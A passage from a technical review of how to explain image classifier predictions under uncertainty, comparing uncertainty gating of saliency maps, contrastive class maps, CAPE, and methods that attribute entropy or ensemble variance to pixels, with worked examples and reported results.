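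Most saliency maps take far less time to compute than LIME explanations. In their image experiment, Mikriukov and colleagues used SmoothGrad, which averaged the gradients of 20 noisy copies of each image. By the formula, gating with 50 dropout passes and half the maps deferred takes 3.0 times as long as computing every map. Even if one gradient takes as long as three ordinary runs, gating takes 1.33 times as long. Unless the software needs the uncertainty estimate for another purpose, gating saves no time here, and the reason to use it is to keep misleading maps from viewers.

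This kind of gate still shows maps for some low-confidence predictions. When two models each give "wolf" and "husky" equal probability, the variance is zero and the software shows the map. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.61 for "wolf" have a variance of 0.036, so the gate may well withhold that map despite the higher confidence. It can also miss mild disagreement about the top class, since probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have a variance of only 0.01.

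### Setting the threshold

A developer can set the threshold $\tau$ by choosing what share of saliency maps to defer. To defer 30%, the developer runs the model on images held out of training and sets $\tau$ at the 70th percentile of their uncertainty. Mikriukov and colleagues took their percentiles from the same 5,000 noisy test samples on which they reported results, so the share deferred was bound to match the target. On new images, the share can differ. If a hospital bought a different scanner, for example, the model might be unsure about most of the new scans, and the software would defer far more than 30% of the maps.

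A threshold set on one dataset can be useless on another, because typical levels of uncertainty differ so much. Mikriukov and colleagues report these averages for four tabular datasets:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 0.0004 | 0.083 | 0.023 |
| Bean varieties | 0.0001 | 0.0083 | 0.026 |
| Rice varieties | 0.0003 | 0.026 | 0.0066 |
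| Protein location in *E. coli* | 0.0016 | 0.0197 | 0.044 |

The random forest's average uncertainty is ten times as high on the wine data as on the bean data. Given the spread of the values in each dataset, a threshold of 0.03 would defer at least 60% of the wines but at most 27% of the beans. Changing the model has an even larger effect. On the wine data, the forest's average uncertainty is about 200 times that of logistic regression, partly because the two models estimate uncertainty differently.

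A percentile threshold adjusts to these levels, but it always selects the same share of the samples used to set it, whether the model's uncertainty is high for half of them or none. Mikriukov and colleagues therefore also measure how unevenly the uncertainty is distributed, dividing its standard deviation by its mean. For the random forest, this ratio is 1.57 on the beans dataset and 0.50 on the wine dataset. They attribute the low value for wine to subjective quality labels, which make the model similarly uncertain about most samples. A gate can't separate such samples well by uncertainty. They recommend adjusting the share of samples deferred for each application.

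### Letting the kind of uncertainty choose the explanation

In 2025, Zhu and colleagues proposed using both kinds of uncertainty to decide which explanation to show, if any. If epistemic uncertainty is high, the software rejects the explanation because the model had too little data near the input. If only aleatoric uncertainty is high, the input probably lies in a region with plenty of data where the classes are mixed. Small changes to the input may then flip the prediction, and a list of important features would be long and unstable. But there should be a counterfactual close to the input, so the software shows that instead. It shows the importance of each feature only if both kinds of uncertainty are low.

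Their counterfactual for an input $x$ is the nearest training example whose label differs from the predicted class $h(x)$, rather than an altered version of $x$. When every model in an ensemble gives similar probabilities to wolf and husky, the software would show the most similar husky in the training set. When one model confidently predicts "wolf" and another "husky", it would show nothing. It would not show a saliency map in either case, whereas Mikriukov and colleagues' gate would allow one in the first case.

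Zhu and colleagues tested the choice between explanations on ten tabular datasets, using a classifier that classifies each input by its seven nearest training examples. When they also measured aleatoric uncertainty from the seven nearest examples, higher uncertainty went with closer counterfactuals on every dataset (rank correlations with distance from −0.45 to −0.89). But this is close to true by definition, because an input whose neighbours have mixed labels must have a nearby example with a different label. When they instead measured aleatoric uncertainty as the average entropy of the trees in a random forest, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to 0.30, with a median of −0.13.

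The results for feature importance depend less on such a built-in link. Zhu and colleagues measured how much SHAP values changed under small changes to the input. With the neighbour-based measure, the values were less stable at high aleatoric uncertainty on seven of the ten datasets, and on nine after the researchers removed the 30% of inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty. With the random forest measure, the values were less stable at high aleatoric uncertainty on all ten datasets before any inputs were removed, and removing those inputs weakened the correlation on five.

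The evidence for rejecting explanations is two individual cases. One is a glass sample whose SHAP explanation relied on two features for which the sample was an outlier. The other is a handwritten digit from MNIST. Zhu and colleagues trained a small network on only 2,000 of the 60,000 training images to limit its performance, picked the test image with the highest epistemic uncertainty, and judged its counterfactual explanation meaningless. They did not test saliency maps on images or ask users whether the selected explanations helped.

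### Those who most want an explanation

The main objection to withholding maps is that people most want an explanation when the model is uncertain. A doctor who can see an obvious tumour doesn't need a heatmap to find it, but may want help with an ambiguous scan, for which the software would withhold the map. Developers also object because a map for an unfamiliar image might reveal that the network was relying on snow in the background.

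Withholding could also be unfair. Ley and colleagues point out that regions with sparse training data may correspond to groups under-represented by age, gender or race. Withholding maps when epistemic uncertainty is high would then deny explanations most often to people in those groups.

The reply is that deferral should come with a statement of why the model is unsure. Zhu and colleagues treat high epistemic uncertainty as an explanation in itself: "This prediction has been made because the model lacks training". This doesn't explain why the model chose the label "wolf", but it tells the viewer why the label deserves little trust. It can also guide a developer, who can respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more labelled examples of the same kind. When the uncertainty is aleatoric, Zhu and colleagues suggest looking for additional features that separate the classes, or a more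 flexible type of model. For a photograph, an additional feature might be a second picture taken from closer up.

Mikriukov and colleagues accept that some applications need an explanation for every input, and suggest showing the uncertainty beside each explanation to indicate how much to trust it. The doctor still sees the map, but this approach relies on the doctor to discount it when the uncertainty is high.

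A general statement that the model lacks relevant training is also the same for every image that triggers it. A doctor can tell from it not to rely on the prediction, but can't tell whether the training data lacked similar tumour shapes, similar scanner noise or pacemakers at the edge of the picture.

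## The case for keeping class maps and comparing them across classes

A class map shows what counts towards a class, whether that class has a probability of 0.98 or 0.41. On this view, the mistake is to show one map alone and let the viewer take it for the reason behind the label. If a well-calibrated classifier gives "wolf" 0.41 and "husky" 0.38, the animal is one of the two 79% of the time, so a viewer who sees both maps will usually see the one for the right label.

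*Deliberative Explanations* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who receives an unexpected diagnosis with a heatmap. The doctor would want to know what other diagnoses the system considered, and might prefer its second suggestion after seeing which regions support them.

A single map is too general for this purpose. Wang and Vasconcelos (2023), in *A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions*, compare it to answering "why is this a truck?" by listing all the truck's parts. The list doesn't show that only the flatbed distinguishes the truck from a car.

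### Contrast maps

A contrast map shows what favours one class over another. The simplest kind subtracts the second class's scores from the first's. For the three patches of the wolf photograph, this gives:

| Patch | Wolf logit | Husky logit | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (muzzle) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A (legs) | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| B (tail) | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Total | 4 | 3.8 | +0.2 |

The contrast adds up to 0.2, the gap between the two logits. The muzzle drops out, and the legs narrowly outweigh the tail. Subtraction also cancels any function that all the logits share, so the hidden shift that can distort a map of one logit doesn't affect the contrast.

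The software has to subtract one class map from another before it rescales them or drops negative values. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) builds the contrast into Grad-CAM by weighting the feature maps with gradients that represent the question "Why P, rather than Q?" Gu, Yang and Tresp did the same for layer-wise relevance propagation in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), after finding that the method's ordinary maps did not discriminate between classes. Their contrastive maps did better than the ordinary ones in an ablation study and in a pointing game, which checks whether a map's brightest point falls on the right object.

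A contrast map leaves out the evidence that both classes share. If we delete the muzzle, the contrast map of the legs and tail stays the same, although "wolf" becomes less probable and "cat" becomes much more probable. A blank patch may therefore contain strong evidence for both animals, or no evidence for either. The map also leaves out every other class. If "coyote" has a probability of 0.21, the viewer needs a second contrast map to see why the model ranked "wolf" above "coyote".

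Wang and Vasconcelos's *SCOUT* proposed a different kind of contrast, which marks regions that are informative of the predicted class but not of a chosen rival. In the 2023 version, the software rescales each class map to run from 0 to 1, reverses the rival's map so that its brightest cells become its darkest, and multiplies the two together with a map of what makes the classifier confident. Without the confidence map, the patch scores above give the legs 0.33 and the other patches 0. Swapping the classes gives the tail 0.27 and the other patches 0. These values no longer add up to the logit gap, but each map is simple to interpret.

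Wang and Vasconcelos used such maps to teach people to tell two similar warblers apart. Before the lesson, every participant answered "don't know". After seeing ten pairs of pictures with the distinguishing regions highlighted, participants answered 95% of the test questions correctly, compared with 77% for those who saw the whole pictures highlighted and 60% for those who saw random regions highlighted. The maps therefore picked out real differences between the species. But the feedback in the lesson used the correct label, which a viewer of an uncertain prediction does not have.

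### Regions that two classes share

The method in *Deliberative Explanations* looks for the shared evidence that a contrast map removes. It outputs a list of what Wang and Vasconcelos call insecurities, each made up of an image region and two classes the region could belong to. For a bird that the network labelled "Pelagic Cormorant", the list had six entries, and the predicted label appeared in only three of them. One of the other three paired two species of raven that share black legs and a fan-shaped tail.

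The method works on the grid of the network's last convolutional layer. It computes a map for each class and one more for a difficulty score, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how hard the image is to classify. In each grid cell, it picks the three classes with the highest values from among the network's five most probable classes. Any two classes that appear together in some cell become a candidate pair. For each pair $(a, b)$, the software multiplies three maps,

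$$m^{(a,b)}_{ij} = m^a_{ij}\, m^b_{ij}\, m^s_{ij},$$

where $m^s$ is the map of the difficulty score and $(i, j)$ is the cell. The cells where the product exceeds a threshold form the region. The product is high only where both classes have support and the classification is difficult.

If we multiply the logit scores of the three patches and leave out the difficulty map, the product for "wolf" and "husky" is 9 for the muzzle and 0 for both the legs and the tail. But Wang and Vasconcelos map softmax probabilities, which makes shared evidence harder to find. If a classifier has only two classes, whatever raises one probability lowers the other by the same amount, so no cell can have a positive gradient for both. In the three-patch example, the muzzle raises the probabilities of "wolf" and "husky" and lowers that of "cat", but its gradients for "wolf" and "husky" are only 0.016 and 0.013. The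 2023 version addresses this by rescaling every map to run from 0 to 1 before multiplying. The muzzle then scores 0.28, while the legs and tail score 0 because each is the lowest point of one of the maps.

Wang and Vasconcelos considered three difficulty scores. The first is one minus the classifier's confidence, and the second is its predictive entropy divided by the highest possible value. The third comes from a separate network, trained alongside the classifier to predict which images will be hard for it.

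Wang and Vasconcelos tested the method on the 100 most difficult test images in each of two datasets, so the results are directly relevant to hard cases. One dataset contains 200 bird species, with 15 body parts marked and described by attributes such as colour and shape. They counted a part as ambiguous for two species if its descriptions were similar, and treated the most similar 20% of combinations as correct answers. Random regions had a precision of about 20%, and every version of the method did substantially better.

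The other dataset contains indoor and outdoor scenes. Here, an object such as a window counts as ambiguous if it is common in both types of scene, and the measure is how well the region overlaps the object:

| Difficulty map | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Separate network | 23.8% |
| None | 23.3% |
| One minus confidence | 21.8% |
| Predictive entropy | 20.7% |

The separate network adds half a percentage point, which is less than the variation between runs without a difficulty map (0.8 points). Using the classifier's own uncertainty scores gives worse results than using no difficulty map, although the scores may have selected different test images. In the 2023 experiments, too, only the separate network improved on the baseline. The method's success therefore seems to come mostly from comparing class maps rather than from measuring uncertainty.

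Wang and Vasconcelos also showed regions to online workers and asked which two of five classes each region could belong to. The workers chose the same pair as the algorithm for 51.9% of its regions, compared with 26.3% of random crops of the same size. This suggests that the regions look ambiguous to people too. The result doesn't establish faithfulness, because a region can look ambiguous to people without affecting the network's probabilities. The 2023 paper has some evidence of faithfulness. The method located ambiguous parts less accurately when the network's weights were random, so its output depends at least partly on what the network has learned.

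### Class maps on a common scale

Comparing class maps is useful only if the maps differ when the evidence for each class differs. *CASE* (2025) tests this by measuring how much the highest-scoring features of two class maps overlap on the same image. Across four network designs and two datasets, most of the five popular class activation map methods tested failed to distinguish competing classes. Overlap alone does not prove that a method is faulty, since the muzzle is rightly the brightest patch for both "wolf" and "husky". But the maps also overlapped for classes with very different meanings, which shared evidence is less likely to explain.

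Chowdhury and colleagues measured the overlap between the maps for the two most probable classes, counting cells above 20% of each map's maximum. For ordinary class activation maps, the overlap was 76% on birds and 84% on ImageNet. They report 100% for Grad-CAM, but that figure is doubtful. Their network, ResNet-50, averages its feature maps and then applies one linear layer. In such a network, Grad-CAM should give the same map as ordinary class activation mapping, apart from scale, so the difference probably comes from the software.

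CAPE, their replacement for the output layer, addresses a further problem: ordinary maps have no common unit, because the software rescales each one separately and softmax does not preserve sums. CAPE turns the class scores in each grid cell into probabilities and gives each cell a weight, so that all the weights add up to 1. If $M_{ijc}$ is the score of class $c$ in cell $(i, j)$ and $\bar M_{ij}$ is the average score of all classes there, the cell's contribution to the class is

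$$\hat P_{ijc} = \frac{\exp M_{ijc}}{\sum_k \exp M_{ijk}} \cdot \frac{\exp \bar M_{ij}}{\sum_{i'j'} \exp \bar M_{i'j'}}.$$

Adding up a class's contributions over all cells gives its probability. Take the earlier image with scores of 6 for "husky" and 0 for "malamute" in one half, and 0 and 4 in the other:

| | Husky | Malamute | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.729 | 0.002 | +0.727 |
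| Second half | 0.005 | 0.264 | −0.259 |
| Total | 0.734 | 0.266 | +0.468 |

Every entry is now a share of a probability, so a viewer can subtract one map from the other. In one of Chowdhury and colleagues' images, the network gave "German shepherd" a probability of 32.9%. No cell contributed more than 2.9 percentage points. After the researchers removed the faintest cells, the rest accounted for 32.8 points.

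Chowdhury and colleagues also rewrite the formula as a single softmax over all cells and classes, with $M_{ijc} + \bar M_{ij}$ as the score. The values again add up to 1, but the two formulas are not equal, and in the example the single softmax gives "husky" a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.73. Anyone implementing the method has to choose one formula and use it for both the prediction and the map.

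CAPE also reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1% to between 74.4% and 74.6%, depending on the training procedure. Its probabilities tend to be less extreme than those of the original layer, so it can assign low confidence to a prediction that the original layer makes with high confidence. The two layers disagree on a non-negligible share of labels, and Chowdhury and colleagues warn against using CAPE to explain the original classifier.

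CAPE's maps tend to suppress regions that similar classes share, such as a dog's torso. On ImageNet, a version of CAPE fitted to an already trained network reduced the overlap between the maps for the top two classes to 11%. But when the researchers multiplied each image by its map, confidence fell by 17.5% on average, compared with 12.6% for ordinary class activation maps. They attribute the larger fall to losing the shared regions, which support the prediction without distinguishing it from the competing class. They offer a second type of map that restores those regions, but its values don't sum to the prediction.

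### Error estimates for class maps

A developer can also keep a single class map and show how much it varies between models. In *Uncertainty in Explanations*, Gurram, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) proposed building epistemic uncertainty into saliency maps so that an analyst could judge how much to trust the classifier.

In *Explainable Image Classification with Reduced Overconfidence for Tissue Characterisation*, Roddan, Xu and colleagues (2025) use a neural network to identify the type of brain tumour in images from a microscope probe during surgery. They run the network ten times with Monte Carlo dropout and compute a saliency map each time. The surgeon sees the average map and a second map of each pixel's coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of its ten values divided by their mean. They advise against trusting a bright area in the average map unless its coefficient is low.

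Averaging seems to improve the map itself. Roddan and colleagues score maps out of 100. A map scores higher if it covers less of the image, if the highlighted pixels alone preserve the prediction, and if recomputing the map from those pixels changes it little. On the tumour images, averaging raised Grad-CAM's score from 76.6 to 77.7 with one network and from 29.3 to 48.0 with another. On ImageNet, averaging raised the score from 67.9 to 72.4.

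None of these scores tests the map of coefficients. Roddan and colleagues treat low coefficients in the bright areas of the average map as a sign of precision, but dividing the standard deviation by the mean makes low coefficients likely there anyway. If every pixel has a standard deviation of 0.1, a pixel with a mean of 0.8 has a coefficient of 0.125, and one with a mean of 0.1 has a coefficient of 1.

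Low variation can also come from a method that is insensitive to the class. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*, Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) combined several ways of estimating uncertainty with different explanation methods and found that Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map, varied little. Gu and colleagues list it among the methods whose maps do not discriminate between classes. If a method draws much the same outline for "wolf" and "husky", the outline may well be similar across different networks too.

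When a region varies a lot between maps, the models disagree about how much it counts towards the class, but the region doesn't necessarily make the prediction uncertain. Suppose the muzzle adds 3 to the wolf logit and the legs add 1 in one network, and the other way round in another. Both regions vary widely, but the logit is 4 in both networks, and both may be confident. Conversely, two identical networks that each give "wolf" and "husky" a probability of 0.5 have identical maps, so there is no variation although the prediction is as uncertain as possible. However, the variation between maps accounts for the variance of the prediction when the mapping method meets certain conditions, so Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro go too far when they call uncertainty in an explanation "unrelated to" explaining a prediction's uncertainty.

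The class being mapped also has to stay the same across dropout passes. When "wolf" and "husky" are nearly tied, some passes will rank "husky" first. If the software maps the top class of each pass, the average map mixes evidence for two animals, and part of the variation between maps comes from switching classes.

Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, estimate variation from noisy copies of the image instead of several models. For each pixel, they count how many copies give it an importance above a chosen threshold. If the pixel's median importance were at or below the threshold, each copy would have at most an even chance of exceeding it, so nine or more out of ten copies would exceed it at most 1.1% of the time. The software can therefore mark pixels as significantly important, significantly unimportant or undecided, without assuming how the importance values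 are distributed. Gan and colleagues assume that the noise hardly changes the network's output. Near a tie, even a small change can reverse the order of the top two classes, so here too the software has to keep mapping the same class.

### When the image supports no class

Comparing maps across classes helps least when nothing in the image supports any class. If the photograph contains none of the three patches, all the logits are 0, each class has a probability of one third, and the map contrasting "wolf" with "husky" is blank. That map is also blank for a photograph of the muzzle alone, which strongly supports both animals. Separate logit maps on a common colour scale would distinguish the two photographs, but only if no shared shift had brightened the maps.

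CAPE distributes a total probability of 1 even when there is no evidence. With three classes and a grid of 7 by 7 cells, every cell would then contribute about 0.007 to every class. A viewer who sees the numbers can tell that no cell favours any class, but rescaling the maps can make tiny differences look like a pattern.

The deliberative method can also produce regions in such a case. In their tests, Wang and Vasconcelos adjusted the threshold so that the regions covered a set share of the image, from 1% to 90%, so the software marks a region whatever the image contains. In 2023 they noted that, in the extreme, all classes may be almost equally probable in part of an image, and they extended the method to compare three classes at a time. On birds, the three-class regions were even more precise than the two-class ones. They think this is because the three species have many attributes in common.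 Comparing three classes therefore helps when several classes share evidence. But if 1,000 classes have probabilities near 0.001 because the image supports none of them, small chance differences determine which two or three the software compares, and the differences between their maps are mostly noise.

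## The case for attributing the uncertainty itself to pixels

If a viewer wants to know why the model is unsure, the map should explain a measure of uncertainty rather than a class score. For the grey animal in the snow, the map should divide the entropy of 1.5 bits, rather than the wolf score, among the pixels.

A class map can miss the source of uncertainty completely. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) give the example of an output that is normally distributed with mean $X$ and standard deviation $Z$. SHAP attributes the prediction entirely to $X$, although $Z$ alone determines how far off the prediction is likely to be. They also ran a simulation with ten inputs, in which five determined the output's mean and the other five determined its variance. They trained one model to predict the mean and another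 to predict the variance, and each model's Shapley values stayed close to zero for the five inputs that did not affect what it was predicting.

In photographs, the pixels that affect the class probabilities are harder to separate from those that affect the entropy. A softmax classifier computes both from the same logits, so the pixels that matter for one usually matter for the other. How much an uncertainty map adds to a class map depends on how the software computes the uncertainty map.

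### What the map has to divide

A developer first has to choose which measure of uncertainty to attribute to pixels. If every model in an ensemble gives "wolf" and "husky" a probability of 0.5 each, a map of the variance across the ensemble is correctly blank, because the models agree. Only a map of the entropy could explain the low confidence.

The shares should also add up to the total, so that a viewer can read them as parts of it. A plain gradient doesn't meet this condition, and it has a worse problem near a tie. For a single network with two classes, the entropy depends only on the probability $P$ of the first-ranked class, and its gradient (in nats) is

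$$\nabla H = \ln\!\left(\frac{1-P}{P}\right)\nabla P.$$

The factor in front is the same for every pixel, so the gradient map of the entropy has the same pattern as the gradient map of the class probability, with the signs reversed. The factor is −0.04 at a confidence of 0.51 and zero at an exact tie. The map is blank at a tie, even though the entropy is at its maximum, because small changes make no difference at a maximum.

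A method can instead explain the total by comparing the photograph with a reference image for which the model is nearly certain. The choice of reference matters a great deal, as the earlier example with three patches shows. The photograph in that example has an entropy of 0.737 nats. One possible reference is a blank image. Another is a clear wolf, with the same muzzle, no curled tail, and legs that add 5 to the wolf logit instead of 1. A third is a clear husky, with the same muzzle, no long legs, and a tail that adds 5 to the husky logit instead of 0.8. The table uses the Shapley rule to divide the change in entropy from each reference to the photograph among the patches.

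| Reference | Entropy of reference | Muzzle | Legs | Tail | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | 1.099 | −0.309 | −0.048 | −0.004 | −0.361 |
| Clear wolf | 0.043 | 0 | 0.629 | 0.065 | 0.694 |
| Clear husky | 0.043 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.645 | 0.694 |

With the blank image as reference, every patch has a negative share. The map explains why the model is more certain than it would be with no evidence, which is the opposite of what the viewer asked. With a clear wolf as reference, the legs get most of the uncertainty because they are much less distinctive than the reference's legs. With a clear husky, the tail gets most of it for the same reason. Both of these maps are correct, but the first explains why the image is not clearly a wolf, and the second explains why it is not clearly a husky.

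### Integrating from an image the model is certain about

Perez and colleagues first applied Integrated Gradients to the entropy. For a classifier of dogs and cats, the map of one photograph highlighted a leash and a human hand as sources of uncertainty, which seems plausible. But Integrated Gradients usually starts from a black baseline image, so it attributes no uncertainty to black pixels, and the straight path from that baseline to the photograph passes through dimmed images unlike anything in the training data. Their own method replaces both the baseline and the path.

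It uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress images into short codes and to turn codes back into images. Let $\psi(z)$ be the image decoded from a code $z$ of $m$ numbers, and $\hat c$ the class that the classifier predicts for the photograph $x$. The software searches for the code $z^0$ that minimises

$$d(\psi(z), x) + \frac{1}{2m}\sum_j z_j^2 - \lambda \log P_{\hat c}(\psi(z)).$$

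The first term keeps the decoded image similar to the photograph, and the second keeps the code typical of the training images. The third, with a large weight $\lambda$, pushes the probability of the predicted class towards 1. For a photograph labelled "wolf", the result should be a similar picture that clearly shows a wolf.

A second search without the third term finds the code $z$ that best reproduces the photograph itself. The software then moves in a straight line from $z^0$ to $z$ and decodes an image at each step, which produces a series of plausible pictures that become gradually more ambiguous. If $\delta(\alpha) = \psi(z^0 + \alpha(z - z^0))$ is the image at step $\alpha$, the share of pixel $i$ is

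$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial H(\delta(\alpha))}{\partial \delta_i}\,\frac{d\delta_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

Each pixel's share is the sum of the changes in entropy that come from changes in that pixel along the path. The autoencoder doesn't reproduce the photograph perfectly, so the path ends with a short straight segment from the decoded image to the real one. The entropy starts near zero, so the shares add up to roughly the entropy of the prediction for the photograph. The maps use one colour for pixels that raise the entropy and another for those that lower it. With several models, the software can compute one map for the total uncertainty and another for the aleatoric part, then subtract the second from the first to get the epistemic part.

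Perez and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and celebrity portraits (CelebA). For the portraits, they trained three classifiers to detect smiles, arched eyebrows and bags under the eyes. The table gives the greatest reduction in entropy in their blurring test when up to 5% of the image (measured by information content) was blurred.

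| Method | Digits | Clothing | Smiles | Eyebrows | Eye bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, plain reference | 50.8% | 19.6% | 7.6% | 9.7% | 11.7% |
| Certain reference, straight path | 87.2% | 43.1% | 17.6% | 21.3% | 15.3% |
| Certain reference, decoded path | 86.6% | 38.6% | 31.8% | 24.3% | 17.3% |
| Difference from CLUE's altered image | 28.9% | 7.6% | 2.8% | 4.3% | 0.7% |

On digits and clothing, the whole improvement comes from starting at an image classified with low uncertainty, and a straight path from there does slightly better than the decoded one. The decoded path clearly helps only for smiles, and even there, blurring the pixels it selects removes less than a third of the entropy.

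The method worked fairly well even with a weak autoencoder. On digits, codes of only 4 numbers gave a reduction of 73.8%, codes of 16 numbers gave 84.6%, and much longer codes added little. But the method needs a generator that can produce realistic images of the right kind, which is easier for portraits than for 1,000 classes of everyday photographs.

These tests don't address another problem with low-confidence predictions. The method always chooses a reference of the predicted class, so when "wolf" barely outranks "husky", a slight change to the photograph can switch the reference from a clear wolf to a clear husky. In the three-patch example, this switch moves nearly all the uncertainty from the legs to the tail. A developer can avoid the jump by computing a map from each reference and showing both.

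### Sending the uncertainty back through the logits

Wang and colleagues wanted a method that needs neither a generator nor a separate search for each image. Their UA-Backprop, published in 2023, starts from an ensemble's uncertainty and passes it back first to the class probabilities, then to the logits, and finally to the pixels.

Entropy is a sum over classes, so it is easy to divide among the class probabilities. If $\bar P_j$ is the average probability of class $j$ over $S$ networks, the class contributes $-\bar P_j \log \bar P_j$ to the total uncertainty. Each class's contribution can be split in the usual way, where the average of $-P_j^s \log P_j^s$ over the networks $s$ is the aleatoric part and the rest is epistemic. $U_j$ denotes whichever of these quantities the developer wants to explain.

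The next step divides each $U_j$ among the logits of a network. The share that goes to logit $i$ depends on how strongly that logit affects the probability of class $j$. With the derivatives of softmax written out, the formula is

$$c^s_{j\to i} = \frac{\exp\bigl((\mathbb{1}[i=j] - P_i^s)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_k \exp\bigl((\mathbb{1}[k=j] - P_k^s)/\tau\bigr)},$$

where $\mathbb{1}[i=j]$ is 1 if the two classes are the same and 0 otherwise, and $\tau$ is a setting that makes the shares more or less even. Logit $i$ collects $U_{z_i}^s = \sum_j c^s_{j\to i}\,U_j$.

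In the last step, the software computes an ordinary class map $M_i^s(x)$ for every logit, makes its values positive and scales them to add up to 1. The uncertainty map is the weighted sum of these maps, averaged over the networks:

$$M(x) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_i U_{z_i}^s\,M_i^s(x).$$

The shares add up at every step, so the values in the finished map sum to the uncertainty. Wang and colleagues mostly use FullGrad for the class maps, but other methods fit the framework.

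The middle step can weaken the link between the uncertainty map and the likely classes. Suppose a network with ten classes gives "wolf" and "husky" a probability of 0.5 each. With the $\tau$ of 0.55 that Wang and colleagues used for colour images, the formula assigns about 27% of the uncertainty to the logits of "wolf" and "husky", and 73% to those of the other eight classes, which have zero probability. With 100 classes, the zero-probability classes receive 97%, so the uncertainty map is close to a plain average of all the class maps. The setting of 0.08 that they used for digits doesn't have this effect, because nearly all of each class's contribution stays with its own logit.

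Wang and colleagues also require every share to be positive or zero. They argue that inputs are always imperfect and so contribute to uncertainty unless they are irrelevant. Perez and colleagues' signed maps contradict this, and so does the muzzle in the three-patch example. The muzzle is the brightest patch on both the wolf and husky maps, and therefore on the UA-Backprop map, yet deleting it raises the entropy. UA-Backprop also relies on maps of single logits, so a shift shared by all the logits can distort its results. Such a shift does not distort Integrated Gradients applied to the entropy.

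In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues used ensembles of five networks on digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They took the 500 images with the highest epistemic uncertainty from each dataset (100 for MNIST). They then blurred up to 5% of the pixels in order of importance, choosing the blur strength separately for each image. The table gives the median of the greatest reduction in epistemic uncertainty.

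| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UA-Backprop | 85.0% | 75.8% | 84.8% | 30.2% |
| FullGrad | 86.9% | 70.9% | 77.2% | 27.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.5% | 77.3% | 82.7% | 27.0% |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 51.5% | 89.6% | 97.1% | 31.8% |
| CLUE | 87.4% | 35.2% | 62.8% | 14.8% |

UA-Backprop does well on all four, though it doesn't come first on any, and it has the best average when the results for 2% of the pixels are included (60.7%, against 58.1% for Blur Integrated Gradients). Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred copy of the image, which may give it an advantage in a test that works by blurring. Blurring the 2% of pixels chosen by random maps reduced the uncertainty by only 2.3% on MNIST and 1.1% on SVHN, so all of these methods find pixels that affect the uncertainty.

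Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment with a known right answer. They replaced a 10 by 10 patch of each test image with the same patch from a training image, and kept the 200 images whose uncertainty rose most. They then placed a box of the same size where the uncertainty map was brightest on average, and counted a success if the box and the patch overlapped by more than half of the area they covered together. UA-Backprop succeeded on 28.5% of images from CIFAR-10, 37.5% from CIFAR-100 and 12.4% from SVHN. FullGrad matched it on CIFAR-10 but scored 29.5% on CIFAR-100 and 11.4% on SVHN, and Integrated Gradients never exceeded 10.5%. The test favours methods that mark compact regions. Still, even the best method missed the patch in most of the images, although the researchers had selected only images where the patch had a large effect.

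UA-Backprop is clearly faster. It took 0.46 seconds to make a map for a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 4.06 seconds for Blur Integrated Gradients and 18.43 seconds for CLUE.

All of this evidence concerns epistemic uncertainty. Wang and colleagues left aleatoric maps out of the blurring test because blurring is likely to add to aleatoric uncertainty. They also report that aleatoric uncertainty is often much larger than epistemic, so maps of total uncertainty look much like aleatoric maps. If all five networks agree that an animal could be a wolf or a husky, the relevant map is the aleatoric one, which the experiments didn't test.

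### Covariance between the maps of an ensemble

Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, explain the variance of an ensemble's predictions. Suppose that $K$ models give the outputs $y_1, \dots, y_K$ for a photograph, with mean $\bar y$. The variance is

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{m}(y_m - \bar y)^2.$$

Now compute a class map for each model with a method whose values add up to the output, so that $y_m = \sum_i R_{im}$, where $R_{im}$ is the value of pixel $i$ in the map of model $m$. If $\bar R_i$ is the pixel's average over the models, then $y_m - \bar y = \sum_i (R_{im} - \bar R_i)$. Squaring a sum produces a term for every pair of pixels:

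$$s^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_m\Bigl(\sum_i (R_{im} - \bar R_i)\Bigr)^2 = \sum_i\sum_j \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_m (R_{im} - \bar R_i)(R_{jm} - \bar R_j)}_{C_{ij}}.$$

Each $C_{ij}$ is the covariance between the class-map values of pixels $i$ and $j$ across the ensemble, so the entries of the covariance matrix add up to the variance of the prediction. This attribution needs no reference image beyond any that the class maps use, because the variance is zero whenever the models agree.

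For a 100 by 100 image, the matrix has 100 million entries, too many to display. Bley and colleagues reduce it to a heatmap either by keeping only the diagonal, which contains each pixel's own variance, or by adding up each column, which divides every joint term equally between its two pixels. A column sum is also the covariance between a pixel's value and the model's output, so the software can compute it without building the matrix.

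The diagonal alone can mislead. Suppose that one model attributes 0.6 to the first pixel and 0.1 to the second, while another attributes 0.1 and 0.6. Both outputs are 0.7, so the variance is zero. Each pixel's value differs from its mean of 0.35 by 0.25, in opposite directions, which gives

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.0625 & -0.0625 \\ -0.0625 & 0.0625 \end{pmatrix}.$$

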